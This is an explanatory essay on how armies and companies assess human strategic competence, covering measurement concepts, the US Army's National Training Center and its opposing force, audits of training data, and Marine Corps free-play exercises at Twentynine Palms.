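# How militaries and organizations assess human strategic competence

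## What strategic competence is and what it takes to measure it

Strategic competence is the ability to choose and adjust ends, means and timing so as to prevail against, or come to terms with, others who adapt. Armies and large companies regularly have to judge it when they decide whom to put in charge of thousands of people in a contest against a capable rival. To assess it, they have developed mock battles against a resident opposing force, unscripted exercises, simulated work observed by trained raters, and panels that review a candidate's record.

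Strategic competence is distinctive because it involves an opponent who adapts. Watts (2008), in *US Combat Training, Operational Art, and Strategic Competence*, a study for a Washington defense think tank, describes strategy in competition as finding or creating advantages and exploiting them over time against "a thinking, reactive adversary". Building a railway also takes foresight and a long commitment of money, but no opponent is adapting to make the plan fail. Watts also warns, following the business scholar Richard Rumelt, that people often mistake goals for strategy. Listing desirable ends is easier than working out how to reach them with scarce resources while someone else tries to prevent it.

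For example, the commander of an army brigade (a few thousand soldiers) might have orders to stop an enemy that can advance along either of two valleys. She must decide where to fight, how much of her force to hold in reserve, and how to make the enemy believe that her main defense is in the other valley. Each choice depends on what the enemy commander will do, which depends on what he thinks she will do. If his scouts see through the deception, her original plan is of little use, and her success depends on how quickly and how well she changes it. She may also do better to make a deal with a local militia than to fight it, which is why the definition includes coming to terms.

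This definition is one of many. In *Enhancing the Strategic Capability of the Army*, a report for the US Army's research institute, Sackett, Karrasch and colleagues (2016) found no agreed definition of strategic thinking in either the academic literature or the Army. They interviewed 30 commanders, staff officers and civilians, 16 of them generals, and asked each to recall a complex, unfamiliar problem that had stretched their skills. Most could list what had to be done, but a surprising number had trouble describing the thinking involved and often talked about leadership instead.

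### Knowledge, leadership and intelligence

Sackett and colleagues collected 58 kinds of knowledge, skill and ability from interviews and the literature, and found that they fell into two groups. Thirty are part of strategic thinking itself, such as gathering information from disparate sources and testing one's own ideas. They called the other 28 enablers because these either support the thinking, as knowing the region does, or help convey it to other people, as communicating well does.

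Technical knowledge is an enabler in this sense, because an officer needs it to make a workable plan but can have all of it and still choose the wrong valley. The brigade commander has to know how far her artillery reaches and how long a battalion needs to cross a river, or her plan will be impossible to carry out. According to the interviews, many of the civilian advisers and junior officers whom senior leaders relied on for expertise could not help turn insights into plans, because that takes a firm grasp of military resources and authorities.

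The ability to motivate people is harder to separate from strategic competence, because both affect the result. A brigade that trusts its commander may fight hard enough to win with a mediocre plan, and a brilliant deception can fail because tired soldiers lit fires where they should have stayed dark. Someone who knows only who won will find it hard to tell whether the plan or the soldiers' motivation decided the outcome.

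General intelligence is even harder to separate from strategic competence, because it seems to be part of it. *Developing Executive Leaders* (Dragoni, Oh and colleagues, 2011) studied 703 executives and found that cognitive ability had the strongest relationship with their strategic thinking competency. Accumulated work experience, meaning how far an executive had progressed from contributor to manager to lead strategist across the main activities of the job, improved the prediction even after controlling for individual characteristics, so intelligence alone is not enough. It is less certain how much of the link with intelligence is real, since assessors may assume that quick and articulate people are strategic.

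Economists avoid that difficulty by watching people play games for money in a laboratory. One common measure is level-k reasoning. A level-0 player picks at random, a level-1 player makes the best reply to level-0 players, a level-2 player makes the best reply to level-1 players, and so on. A level-1 brigade commander would plan against an enemy who chooses his valley by tossing a coin, while a level-2 commander would plan against an enemy who assumes that she chooses hers that way.

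Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, applied this measure to 394 students who each played 25 matches of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players gain from cooperating but each can gain more, for a while, by exploiting the other. At the start of each match, students chose one of ten strategies for the whole match, such as always defecting or copying the opponent's last move. In the first and last matches, they also stated which strategies they expected from the others. Students with higher scores on a test of abstract reasoning were more likely to be at level 2 than at level 1, and the group shifted toward level 2 with experience. This agrees with the finding from the executives that intelligence and practice both help.

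*On the persistence of strategic sophistication* (Georganas, Healy and Weber, 2015) estimated people's levels of strategic reasoning in two families of games and found no correlation between them. Knowing which of two people reasoned more deeply in one family did not help predict which would do so in the other. Laboratory games are much simpler than a military campaign, so this result is not enough to conclude that there is no general strategic ability. But it is a reason to be cautious about judging a commander from one exercise.

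### The levels of war

Most military assessment tests tactical skill. Military theorists divide war into three levels. Tactics is the conduct of battles and engagements. The operational level is the design of campaigns, that is, which battles to fight, in what order and for what purpose. Strategy connects the campaigns to the political aims of the war. Watts illustrates the levels with the 1991 Gulf War. An American cavalry regiment's fight with an Iraqi division in the desert was tactical, the plan to win control of the air and destroy the Republican Guard was operational, and forcing Iraq out of Kuwait and restoring the Kuwaiti government was strategic.

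The word "strategic" can therefore refer to a level of war or to a kind of competence. The brigade commander fights at the tactical level, but choosing where to fight and how to deceive requires strategic competence as defined above, because she must account for an opponent who adapts. Sackett and colleagues likewise confirmed through interviews that strategic thinking can occur at any level.

Watts distinguishes tactics from strategy more sharply. He argues that tactical decisions rest mainly on intuition, which he describes as quickly recognizing a familiar pattern, while campaigns and strategies demand slow, deliberate reasoning about problems with no clear-cut solution. His tactical example is Michael Riley, the air-defense officer aboard the British destroyer *Gloucester* in February 1991. Riley saw a radar contact that was either an Iraqi missile or a returning American aircraft, was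 sure within seconds that it was a missile, and shot it down. He was right, but analysts had to replay the radar tape many times before they understood which cue he had picked up. The cue was extremely subtle, but Riley had only two possibilities to choose between, which is rarely true for a campaign planner.

The evidence for a sharp boundary between tactical and strategic skill is weaker than the examples suggest. Watts relies on an official American review of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which concluded that training had given US forces an overwhelming advantage in tactics while critical operational capabilities remained "essentially untrained". He infers that the two levels need different mental skills, but the finding could equally mean that people do badly at what they have not practiced. He also cites the German army of the Second World War, which fought better than any army it faced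 but was ruined by strategic blunders such as invading the Soviet Union without first putting industry on a war footing. But Hitler made those blunders, so the case is weak evidence about whether a good tactician can become a good strategist.

Success at one level does not prove ability at the next, yet most institutions that assess commanders test only the lower two levels and infer ability at the third. Training centers stage battles, and some staff exercises and courses cover campaigns. Nobody can stage the political outcome of a war, which takes years to emerge and depends on allies and voters, so an army that appoints someone to its highest posts is extrapolating from performance at the lower levels.

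### The vocabulary of measurement

Whatever the method, psychologists judge it by a handful of standard ideas, and each has an equivalent in the brigade's battle.

The criterion is the later outcome that an assessment is supposed to predict, such as how well a commander's superiors rate her after two years in charge of a brigade. Air forces have a clear criterion for pilot selection because a student either completes flight school or does not. *Pilot Selection Methods* (Carretta and Ree, 2000) cites estimates from the late 1980s that each failure cost the US Air Force between $50,000 and $80,000, so the savings from a better test soon become clear. Strategic competence has no such obvious criterion. Victory depends on much besides the commander, and the people who decide promotions may simply repeat the original assessment.

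A measurement is reliable to the extent that repeating it gives the same result. If two experienced officers watch the same commander in the same battle and one rates her deception plan excellent while the other rates it poor, the rating is unreliable, and no later calculation can make it reliable.

Predictive validity is the correlation between scores on an assessment and a later measure of the performance it is meant to predict. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. An exercise would have predictive validity if commanders who did well in it also tended to do well in their next command. Even good selection methods for ordinary jobs reach only about 0.4.

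Range restriction is the weakening of that correlation when researchers can observe only people who passed an earlier selection. If an army gives brigades only to colonels who excelled in an exercise, all the brigade commanders it can study will have high scores, and the exercise will look like a poorer predictor than it is. Researchers correct for this, but sometimes too much. According to a summary by SIOP, the American society of work psychologists, an influential critique by Paul Sackett of the University of Minnesota (a different Sackett from the Army researcher) and three co-authors found that overcorrection in earlier reviews had inflated the results for many methods. Many validation studies had tested employees who had not been hired on the basis of the test being studied, but the reviews corrected these studies as heavily as the ones that followed real applicants.

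Construct validity concerns whether a score reflects the ability it is named after. A "strategic thinking" score that mostly rewards confident speaking lacks it, however well the score predicts promotion. The ability itself is the construct, which *Evidence for Test Validation* (Sireci and Benítez, 2023), following the classic definition, treats as an attribute that testers postulate and assume is reflected in performance. Construct validity is the most demanding requirement for measuring strategic competence. Sackett and colleagues note that some existing tools award points for "having a vision", which is a product of strategic thinking and says little about how the person arrived at it. Gill and Rosokha had the same problem in their far simpler game. Two students may both decide always to defect, one because she expects opponents to choose at random and the other because she expects them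 to defect too. The researchers could distinguish their reasoning only because they had also asked about beliefs. Similarly, a commander's decision to defend the right valley doesn't show whether she anticipated the enemy's plan or guessed.

### Four methods and three purposes

Armies and companies rely mainly on four methods, and each suits a different question.

- At a training center, a standing opposing force (a unit whose job is to play the enemy) fights the brigades and battalions that come to train, to find out whether this unit can beat a practiced enemy.
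- In a free-play exercise each side chooses its own actions and nobody fixes the outcome beforehand, so that observers can see what this leader does when unscripted.
- In an assessment center, which despite its name is a method and not a place, several trained assessors rate candidates across several simulated tasks to learn how each one behaves in simulated work.
- In a review of the record, a selection board of senior officers or a company's directors look at what this leader has achieved so far.

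Only the assessment center is designed to assess individuals. An exercise against an opposing force tests a whole brigade, and the result also depends on luck, so anyone judging the commander has to account for luck and for the work of the staff, the mechanics and the rest of the brigade.

The purpose of an assessment also matters. In *Strategic thinking mindset*, a presentation from the Army's research institute, Weyhrauch (2018) lists four reasons to assess strategic thinking: identification, selection, development and evaluation. Three purposes are enough here: training, to make people better; selection, to pick the right people; and research, to find out what the ability is and what affects it. Sireci and Benítez stress that a test is valid for a particular use, not in itself, so a method that works for one purpose may be worthless for another.

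The clearest conflict is between training and selection. Training works best when people can try things and fail. Officers interviewed by Sackett and colleagues said that Army culture discourages risk, and some recalled being most inventive in assignments where failure already looked certain and they had nothing to lose. Yet Watts reports that before the September 2001 attacks, advancement to brigade and division command depended heavily on performance at the National Training Center, the US Army's main site for mock battles. A commander whose next promotion depends on a mock battle has good reason to choose a safe plan over a clever deception. The center may still train her brigade well, but her decisions there partly reflect her desire to protect her career.

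Conversely, a course with a teaching syllabus can in practice serve as an assessment. The British Higher Command and Staff Course, as Watts described it in 2008, lasted four months and had 31 participants, most of them around the rank of colonel. Its staff watched to see who could move from tactics to designing campaigns, an agility that, according to Watts, officers at that stage of a career either have or lack. For the army's own participants, the end-of-course report was key to selection for brigade command. This may be a sensible way to choose commanders, but because the report helps decide who is promoted, promotion to brigade command cannot serve as independent evidence that the course picks the right people.

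Researchers want many people to face the same problem, preferably several times, with a record of what they believed as well as what they did. Trainers and selectors can't easily meet these conditions. Gill and Rosokha could because their experiment had only ten strategies. If a training center gave every visiting brigade the same battle, later brigades would soon know the answer in advance, since commanders talk to each other. Sackett and colleagues concluded that by 2016 the US Army had no carefully validated instrument for assessing strategic thinking, and that classroom instructors and training-center observers assessed it case by case with hardly any common standard.

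## Standing opposing forces at live training centers

The National Training Center at Fort Irwin, in California's Mojave Desert, has a resident regiment that serves as its standing opposing force. *The Origins and Development of the National Training Center, 1976-1984* (Chapman, 1992) traces the center to the mid-1970s, when American officers believed that the Soviet Union and its allies had more troops and roughly equal technology. A handful of senior officers thought better training could make up much of the difference. The first battalions trained at Fort Irwin in October 1981, and for a few months they fought only each other. In January 1982, a resident opposing force schooled in Soviet tactics began playing the enemy.

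The US Army has two more live centers, at Fort Polk in Louisiana and at Hohenfels in Germany. It also runs a program from Fort Leavenworth in Kansas in which division and corps headquarters fight an opposing force in a computer simulation. These places appeal to anyone assessing strategic competence because they provide an opponent who adapts, which an interview or a written test can't.

### A rotation, from arrival to take-home package

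U.S. Army Regulation 350-50, *Combat Training Center Program* (2018), sets the rules for a brigade's stay at a center, which the Army calls a rotation. Before the rotation, the commander and her staff practice planning together for seven or eight days. A regular brigade's companies should already be able to maneuver and shoot when they arrive, and its battalions should be able to do so by the time they leave.

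On arrival, the brigade assembles its people and equipment and moves into the training area as it would after landing in a foreign country. The opposing force may try to disrupt even this stage, before the missions begin. *National Training Center's Potential Has Not Been Realized* (1986), an audit by the General Accounting Office for Congress, describes a unit's missions in the mid-1980s as 14 days of exercises drawn from about eight battle scenarios, including attacks and defenses, by day and by night. The center changed the scenarios each time, so returning soldiers met new problems.

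Officers at the center play the brigade's higher headquarters and give it orders, such as to hold a pass or take a town. The brigade commander therefore has little say over ends, but she decides where, when and with what to carry out the orders. She may have some chance to negotiate with hired role players, who act as mayors, police chiefs and shopkeepers, though how much has varied between centers. GAO's audit *Full Training Benefits From Army's Combat Training Centers Are Not Being Realized* (1999) found that units at Fort Irwin dealt with local officials only before the exercises began, while Fort Polk made such dealings part of the exercise.

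Lasers replace live ammunition in battles against the opposing force. Soldiers and vehicles carry sensors that register hits, so both sides know at once when someone has scored a kill or a near miss. This removes much of the old argument in mock battles about who shot whom. Because a laser beam travels in a straight line, it can simulate a tank's gun but not a howitzer firing over a hill, so people or computers still have to work out what artillery, mines and gas would have done. The brigade fires real ammunition at targets in separate exercises, which test gunnery and coordination but not how well it fights an enemy that changes its plan.

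Observer-controllers, whom the Army now calls observers, coaches and trainers, follow the brigade at almost every level. The Army's regulation provides for round-the-clock coverage of the brigade and battalion command posts, three observers for each company, and one or two for each platoon. An observer in the command post can hear why a commander chose one valley over another, which the outcome alone can't reveal.

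After a mission, the observers lead an after-action review. They are supposed to let soldiers and leaders work out for themselves what happened, why, and what to do about it, and the unit's own leaders should run the discussion at least once in a rotation. In the 1980s, observers could use recorded radio traffic, film from one mountaintop camera and eight mobile ones, and a computer display of where everyone had been. The display helped because hardly anyone in a battle sees more than a small part of it. A company commander who was sure the enemy had appeared without warning could see on the screen which gully they had used and when someone might have noticed them.

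The brigade then takes home a package of materials, which in the 1980s contained videotaped summaries of the reviews, map overlays of each side's movements, and a diagnosis of weaknesses to work on.

### What the Army may use the results for

Under the regulation, commanders must consider the feedback from a rotation when they judge whether a unit is ready to deploy. The senior officer responsible for the unit's training uses this feedback to decide whether the unit can move on to something harder or take on a particular mission. Leaders also receive an assessment of their own leadership and how it affected the missions, so they know what to improve. The centers send their observations to the Center for Army Lessons Learned, which shares them across the service.

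The regulation neither permits nor forbids counting a lost battle against a commander in her performance rating. One clause bars any use of the centers beyond their training mission unless the responsible senior commanders approve, but it concerns what happens at the center. It would hardly stop a general who has watched a brigade flounder there from remembering it when he next writes an evaluation.

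The U.S. Army also describes shifting its emphasis from giving each brigade or battalion commander a rotation during his or her time in command to preparing whole units for combat. The earlier emphasis fits Watts's report that careers once depended heavily on performance at Fort Irwin, because an army that regarded the center partly as a test of commanders would give each one a rotation. But one rotation per commander would also make sense purely as training, so the passage doesn't settle whether the Army saw the center partly as a test.

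The regulation does include other provisions meant to make it safe to fail. It states that retraining on a task "is not an indication of failure". It also requires scenarios in which the outcome is not assured and an opposing force with "an equal chance to win", though in practice the chances have rarely been equal.

### Why the resident force usually wins

For much of its history, the opposing force at Fort Irwin has been the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment. Colonel John Rosenberger, who commanded the regiment in the late 1990s, had fought against it and observed it for 12 years before taking command. He writes in *Insights from the National Training Center's Opposing Force, Pt. 1* that visiting brigades seldom beat the regiment, although it had the oldest fighting equipment in the active Army and, like other units, lost about 40 percent of its people every year. About a thousand newcomers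 had to learn the job each year.

Rosenberger attributes the regiment's success mainly to the fact that its tanks, infantry, engineers and artillery live, train and fight together permanently, while a visiting brigade is partly a collection of units that have seldom worked with each other. He rejects the explanation that the regiment simply fights more often and knows the ground. He compares a visiting brigade facing the regiment to a neighborhood pick-up team playing the Denver Broncos. The regiment also keeps its methods simple. It uses three manuals, and its companies practice a handful of drills until they meet the standard. Every soldier and leader must pass examinations before fighting with the regiment, and for leaders these include written and oral tests and demonstrations on the ground. According to Rosenberger, the rest of the Army required no such examinations of its battalion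 and brigade commanders.

The regiment spends more time preparing than planning. According to Rosenberger's *Insights from the National Training Center's Opposing Force, Pt. 3*, after the regimental commander issues his order, his subordinates take a ten-minute break and then explain the plan back to him so he can check that they understood it. The staff talks through the whole battle over a map. Seven or eight hours after the order, all the subordinate commanders gather around a large terrain model and rehearse two or three versions of the battle in two hours. The reconnaissance leaders go first, walking their chosen routes on the model and saying what they expect to see. Each unit then holds its own rehearsal with every vehicle commander present. The preparation is thorough enough that a junior sergeant or corporal may end the battle commanding a company and still know what to do with it.

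During the battle the regimental commander says little. He listens to his subordinates tell each other what they see, and makes perhaps one or two decisions. If a reconnaissance team fails to reach its post, another goes out at once.

Rosenberger gives repetition and terrain a larger role in his account than his disclaimer suggests. He calls frequency of training absolutely critical, and he describes walks over the terrain, in the desert where the regiment will fight, as its most influential training tool. Visiting brigades arrived every month, but a given unit came back only about once in 18 months, so the regiment had fought many battles on that ground for each one that a visitor had. It is hard to say how much of its advantage the regiment would keep at another center. Sending it to one as the visiting unit would be an obvious test, but Rosenberger reports no such trial. He is also explaining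 the success of his own command, and he gives no figures for wins and losses.

Still, if he is even partly right, the regiment's record suggests that ordinary soldiers with old equipment and constant turnover can become a formidable opponent through practice, shared habits and rehearsal, with little reliance on a brilliant commander. Most of the thinking takes place before the battle, and many people share in it.

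### What a loss is worth as evidence

When nearly everyone loses, a loss is weak evidence of a commander's ability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strong commander would lose 80 percent of her battles with the regiment and a weak one 95 percent. If a general initially thinks a commander is equally likely to be strong or weak, seeing her lose once should lower his estimate that she is strong from 50 percent to about 46. Seeing her win would raise it to 80. A win is therefore much stronger evidence than a loss, provided that nobody made the battle easier for her, but an assessor who sees only a handful of missions will often see no wins.

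A loss also reflects the performance of the whole brigade, not just its commander. In 1999 GAO's auditors and the commander of the opposing force watched a visiting unit begin a deliberate attack (a planned assault on a known position), which soon turned into an advance in search of the enemy. The opposing commander concluded that the visiting commander had no effective control of his unit and no plan for reconnaissance, and that the unit had no plan for getting through obstacles. He thought this was typical of the units then training at Fort Irwin. An assessor can learn far more from this diagnosis than from the result, because it identifies decisions that somebody failed to make. But it is the judgment of one officer, who was also the unit's opponent.

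Shortages of soldiers and working vehicles also make it harder to assess commanders. Infantry battalions that trained at Fort Polk in 1998 brought on average 42 of their 54 authorized rifle squads, many with about six soldiers instead of nine. At Fort Irwin, about 15 percent of tank and fighting-vehicle crews missed training on an average day because their vehicles had broken down. A commander can't outmaneuver an opponent with a company whose vehicles don't run, although an assessor might fairly ask how well she adjusted her plan to what she had.

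The better evidence is therefore how a commander changes over the rotation. A commander who loses the first battle because she neglected reconnaissance, and fixes that by the third, has shown some ability to adjust, even if she loses the third too. The observers see this happen, but turning what they see into a score that is comparable between brigades has proved much harder.

### The study of seven brigades

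Researchers have tried to find out what separates units that do well from units that do badly. Keesling and Ford (2002), in *Relationships Among CCF Performance, Optempo, and Mission Performance*, analyzed seven brigades that went to Fort Irwin in fiscal years 1989 and 1990. They finished the study in 1994 for the US Army Research Institute, which published it eight years later with a warning on the cover that it might not meet the institute's scientific standards.

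Each brigade brought two task forces, which are battalions with other kinds of units attached. After every mission, the observer-controllers judged whether the task force had succeeded. A brigade could earn up to twelve successes in the force-on-force missions, and the seven brigades earned between zero and five. Keesling and Ford then correlated each brigade's number of successes with other information about the brigade, most of it from surveys. The table shows the most informative results.

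| Measure | Where it came from | Correlation with success |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of equipment hindered training | Officers, before the rotation | -.93 |
| Duties for the home base hindered training | Officers, before the rotation | -.78 |
| Friendship among soldiers | Squad and crew members, before the rotation | .76 |
| Realistic opposing force at home | Company officers, after the rotation | .73 |
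| Officers in place for at least four months | Surveys before and after | .63 |
| Miles driven per combat vehicle in six months | Odometer readings | .60 |
| Tank crews' level on a gunnery simulator | Simulator records | -.61 |
| Company commanders' skill | Their superiors, before the rotation | .21 |
| Task force commanders' communication | Their staffs, before the rotation | .19 |
| Task force commanders' decision making | Their staffs, before the rotation | -.15 |

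The data can't show that commanders' decisions don't matter. With seven cases, the usual 95 percent interval around a correlation of -.15 runs from about -.81 to .68, so good decision making could help a great deal or hurt. The ratings came from the commanders' own staffs, who may not have been frank and had not yet seen their commander fight the regiment. Averaging the two task forces in each brigade would also hide the difference between a good commander and a poor one. All of these officers had already passed the Army's selection for command, so range restriction may have weakened any correlation.

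The equipment result is much stronger. Even with seven cases, the interval stays well below zero, and the officers had complained before they knew how the rotation would go. The result for a realistic home opponent deserves more suspicion, because company officers rated that opponent after the rotation. Those who had just lost badly had good reason to decide that their home opponent had been too easy.

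Such correlations can easily mislead. The simulator figure means that brigades whose crews had advanced further in the simulator did worse, but the simulator probably did no harm. Keesling and Ford point out that some battalions belonged to a program that kept soldiers together for a long time. Their crews reached high levels in the simulator but trained less in the field, and they tended to do worse at Fort Irwin.

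The most impressive number in the study is also the least trustworthy. Keesling and Ford fitted a formula that predicts successes from two things, the miles driven and the percentage of officers who had been in place for at least four months:

successes = -15.07 + 0.006163 × miles + 0.1642 × officer stability

The formula gives just under three successes for a brigade with 500 miles per vehicle and 90 percent stability. It accounts for 91 percent of the variation in successes among the brigades (R-squared = .91).

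With seven brigades, though, a formula like this could easily fit by luck. It has three adjustable numbers, so almost any pair of measures could match three brigades perfectly. The larger problem is how the researchers selected officer stability. They started with mileage, which an earlier study had linked to success, and then used an algorithm to find which of 22 other measures improved the fit most. Mileage alone explains about 36 percent of the variation. If all 22 measures had been random numbers, unrelated to each other or to anything else, adding the best one would typically have raised that above 80 percent, and about one time in seven to 91 percent or more.

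Keesling and Ford knew that chance could inflate the fit, and they report an adjusted value of .87. But that adjustment corrects only for the two measures in the formula, not for the 21 that the search rejected. They also resampled the seven brigades a hundred times, which shows how much the fit varies for the chosen pair but doesn't repeat the search. Lack of equipment, by itself, would have explained about 86 percent. So the data fit at least two quite different explanations of why brigades succeed, and seven brigades from three divisions are too few to choose between them. Choosing between them would require writing down the formula, waiting for another twenty or thirty brigades, and checking how well it predicts their results. The study has no such second sample for the two-part formula.

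### Why the centers' data could not rank units

A larger comparison should have been possible, because the Army built its training center at Fort Irwin partly to measure the effectiveness of units, weapons and tactics. It told Congress that the center would collect objective data on them, and it spent more than $76 million on instruments to record the battles. In 1986, GAO concluded that the center provided realistic training but had failed to measure effectiveness objectively.

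The most immediate problem was that the instruments lost track of vehicles in valleys and trenches, where skilled crews drive for cover. Some shots, hits and kills were never recorded. Other entries were wrong, and the display showed vehicles as destroyed when they were still fighting. Army analysts judged that the digital tapes had negligible value for analysis. These errors distort comparisons between commanders more than random noise would, because a unit that used the terrain well would disappear from the record more often than one that drove across open desert.

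The Army had never settled what it wanted to know, so better instruments would not have been enough. It had planned to have performance standards by June 1981, a month before the center became operational, but missed that date. In December 1983, its analysts successfully tested a method for measuring a unit's performance in one of the eight battle scenarios, using a list of critical tasks with a standard for each. They planned to do the same for the other seven, but the work stopped. Officials at Fort Irwin blamed a lack of resources and said that the Army Research Institute had taken over the task. The analysts' successors didn't know the reason, but speculated that the method had looked too much like a way of recording success and failure. They told the auditors that the Army did not want to test or compare units because commanders might then try to hide known weaknesses.

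That last reason is the conflict between training and selection again, and more money wouldn't remove it. A commander will be slower to admit in a review that she forgot to cover the southern valley if the admission lowers her brigade's ranking.

By 1999, thirteen years later, little had changed. The three centers cost about $1 billion a year. A different contractor collected data at each center with its own software, so nobody could combine the results, and one Army study found that 90 percent of the instrument data never reached the office that was supposed to archive them. The Army still had no standard measures of whether the centers were improving its units. In another report, GAO examined evaluations of unit training more broadly, because higher commands and the Joint Chiefs of Staff relied on them to decide which forces to send on operations. GAO criticized unrealistic training at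 home bases and ambiguous evaluations.

The 1999 audit also found that units were arriving less prepared than before, which made results harder to compare. GAO surveyed the commanders of all 123 active-duty battalions that had trained at a center in fiscal 1998, and nearly half of the 96 who replied said their unit had been only somewhat or marginally ready for battalion-level tasks. In response, the centers capped the opposing force's use of mines, chemical weapons and artillery. They also limited how many vehicles its scouts could destroy with artillery at night, so that the visiting unit would have enough left to start its mission in the morning.

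Giving weaker units an easier opponent makes sense for training, since a brigade that loses half its tanks early won't learn much about attacking. But it makes the results a poor measure of a unit's ability. Two brigades with the same number of successes may have fought opponents of very different strength, and beating a weakened regiment shows less than beating one at full strength. One Army official told the auditors that many commanders went home with too high an opinion of their units for this reason. The 2018 regulation still allows the centers to adjust the opposing force's capabilities to suit the training objectives, while also promising an equal chance to win.

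Eighty-three percent of the commanders who replied to the survey found the exercises very useful for their units' proficiency, but the improvement was hard to keep. Within 90 days of the rotation, 57 percent of the battalions had lost their operations officer, who runs battle planning, and 21 percent had lost their commander. About a third of the commanders found the take-home package of little or no use, and one received it three months late. Even an accurate assessment of a battalion can go out of date in a few months because the people it describes have moved on.

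### When the opponent changes

An opposing force also has to keep up with real enemies. In 1999 Fort Irwin and Hohenfels still mostly portrayed a Soviet army of the 1970s, so commanders were learning to beat an opponent they were unlikely to meet. The regulation now calls for a "learning" opposing force with the capabilities of modern threats, including cyberattacks, electronic warfare and interference with satellites. The current rules at Fort Irwin, the National Training Center's *Exercise Operating Procedures* (2025), have separate sections on intercepted signals, human sources, counterintelligence and mapping data. A commander today can find her enemy in more ways than Rosenberger's regiment could with its scouts and radios, but she can also be detected in more ways.

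The opposing force in Germany has gone further and brought in people who have fought in the war it is trying to portray. In April 2026, Nemesis, a Ukrainian drone regiment, joined it for Combined Resolve, an exercise held there. This helps with training because soldiers who have never had to hide from drones can learn what it is like before they have to do it in combat.

A guest opponent makes the results of an exercise harder to interpret. If a company loses to experienced drone crews on the first day, the loss may show only that it has never faced such an opponent, and even the army's most talented commander might lose the same way. What the commander does on the second day is more informative. She might spread out her vehicles, move at night, put up decoys or attack the drone operators, and an observer can record whether she worked out why she had lost or merely tried something else. But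 her results can't fairly be compared with those of a commander who came the year before and faced fewer drones. To compare them, an army would have to give both commanders the same opponent, and an opponent that doesn't change will gradually stop resembling the enemy.

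## Free-play exercises and the limits put on them

Soldiers in the opposing force at Fort Irwin may act as they like in a fight. Their commander can think freely but is restricted in how he acts, because his job is to create the conditions in which a visiting unit can train. Major General Dean Cash, who once ran the training center there, explained this in *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), the transcript of a U.S. Department of Defense press briefing. A free-play exercise loosens that restriction and lets both commanders fight to win.

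Suppose the brigade commander with two valleys to defend faces an enemy who has complete freedom. He can choose his route and timing, send trucks up one valley with their headlights on as a decoy while his tanks take the other, or retreat to lure her out of position. He can also change his aim and attack her fuel depot instead of either valley. She has the same freedom, and can give up ground to save her force. Few exercises allow all of this. Organizers generally want to rehearse a particular kind of operation, so they tend to assign the aims and leave timing, routes and deception more open.

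In the most scripted exercises, the enemy appears at an agreed place and time and then loses. *Current Training and Maneuver Warfare*, an article in the professional journal Marine Corps Gazette, criticizes exercises as unchallenging when the scenario keeps the enemy from interfering with the training objectives. A training center's opposing force has more freedom, since it can fight its own battle within the center's limits. In the freest exercises, both commanders plan for several days of fighting without knowing what the other will do. Even these exercises have boundaries, safety rules and a fixed end date.

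US Marine Corps doctrine holds that Marines can practice the art of war only in opposed, free-play exercises. Majors Matthew Hawkins and Zachariah Riley, two planners at the Marines' desert training command, quote this in the Marine Corps Gazette (2021) and contrast the art with the science of war, meaning techniques such as coordinating live artillery fire. The doctrine has no data behind it, but there is a good argument for it. A commander can't show that she anticipates an opponent's intentions when the enemy follows a script and has none of his own. The practice is much older than the current doctrine. In 1941, according to an article in Small Wars Journal, the US Army had around 400,000 soldiers maneuver against each other over 3,400 square miles of Louisiana.

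### The Marine exercise at Twentynine Palms

The Marine Corps had largely given up free play at its desert base at Twentynine Palms, California, by the time Major General William Mullen took command there in 2016. In his foreword to *Khaos Company* (Hanks and Murray, 2021), a company commander's account of a later exercise, Mullen writes that Marines had come to treat every operation as a set course with a script. When he visited Ukraine, officers told him that rockets had landed on a battalion commander's position within two minutes of him speaking on the radio. Mullen thought of the long radio conversations he had heard American commanders hold.

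Mullen toured the Army's training centers and wanted something similar, but the Marine Corps could not afford a full-time opposing force. It invites other units to play the enemy instead, and he says it has never run short of volunteers. The base held its first free-play exercise in many years in May 2018. The large version is now called the MAGTF Warfighting Exercise, after the Marines' term for a combined force of ground troops, aircraft and supply units. Marines first practice with live ammunition in a separate exercise, then face an opposing force without it. The command also created an Adversary Force Exercise, built around a reinforced battalion with extra technology, to provide a strong enough opponent on the ground.

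The exercise of November 2019 involved more than 15,000 people, 12,000 of whom the 2nd Marine Division brought from North Carolina. Its opponent was the 7th Marine Regiment, with two Marine battalions, a British commando unit, a tank company, artillery, drones and aircraft. The division had to hold caves full of military equipment until reinforcements arrived to use it. The division's commander, Major General David Furness, writes in the Marine Corps Gazette's *MWX 1-20 Summary from CG, 2d MARDIV* (2020) that he wanted to fight without control of the air and wanted his decisions to have real results rather than computer-simulated ones.

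The exercises were realistic only up to a point. After each engagement, referees, whom the Marines call coyotes, stopped the fighting in that area to decide who counted as dead. The adversary force was smaller than the army it represented, so its units had several lives, and a beaten company went back a few hills and started again. The division's Marines had only one life each. Live firing elsewhere on the base closed some routes. The exercise controllers also influenced the plans. Shortly before the start, they told one of the division's regiments that the enemy could pass through the main base if it captured certain mountains, which opened a gap that the regiment had not planned to defend.

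The exercise ran from November 1 to its scheduled end on November 9, with play starting on the evening of the 3rd. The division began a long after-action review when it got home, and Furness asked all participants to write articles about what they had seen. His model was the Navy and Marine Corps fleet exercises before the Second World War, and the frankness with which officers of that time criticized their own performance.

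### Captain Hanks and the two passes

Captain Matthew Hanks, whose company had 83 Marines and sailors, had to close the gap, which consisted of two mountain passes that infantry and small vehicles could cross. The usual approach is to put platoons in the passes, where the terrain forces attackers close together, and the lieutenant colonel above him wanted him to do that.

Hanks decided to leave the passes empty. His sergeants had suggested a network of ambushes along the approaches, arranged so that an enemy who maneuvered against one would expose himself to another. When Hanks walked the ground, he found it much more broken than it looked on the map, with gullies that could hide whole companies, so his company was too small to cover everything behind the passes. He also reasoned that the enemy knew Marine doctrine and would expect to find him in the passes. He explained this to the lieutenant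 colonel, who let him keep his plan.

For most of the first night, drones flew over the company's positions. Hanks was sure that one had seen them, but he stayed because he guessed that anyone who spotted a few Marines there would take them for lookouts. At about half past four on the second night, enemy artillery saturated the area around the northern pass, where there was nobody. Around sunrise, an enemy company walked toward the pass. One of Hanks's lieutenants waited to open fire until it was one small rise away, and the referees ruled that the enemy company had lost 80 percent of its people.

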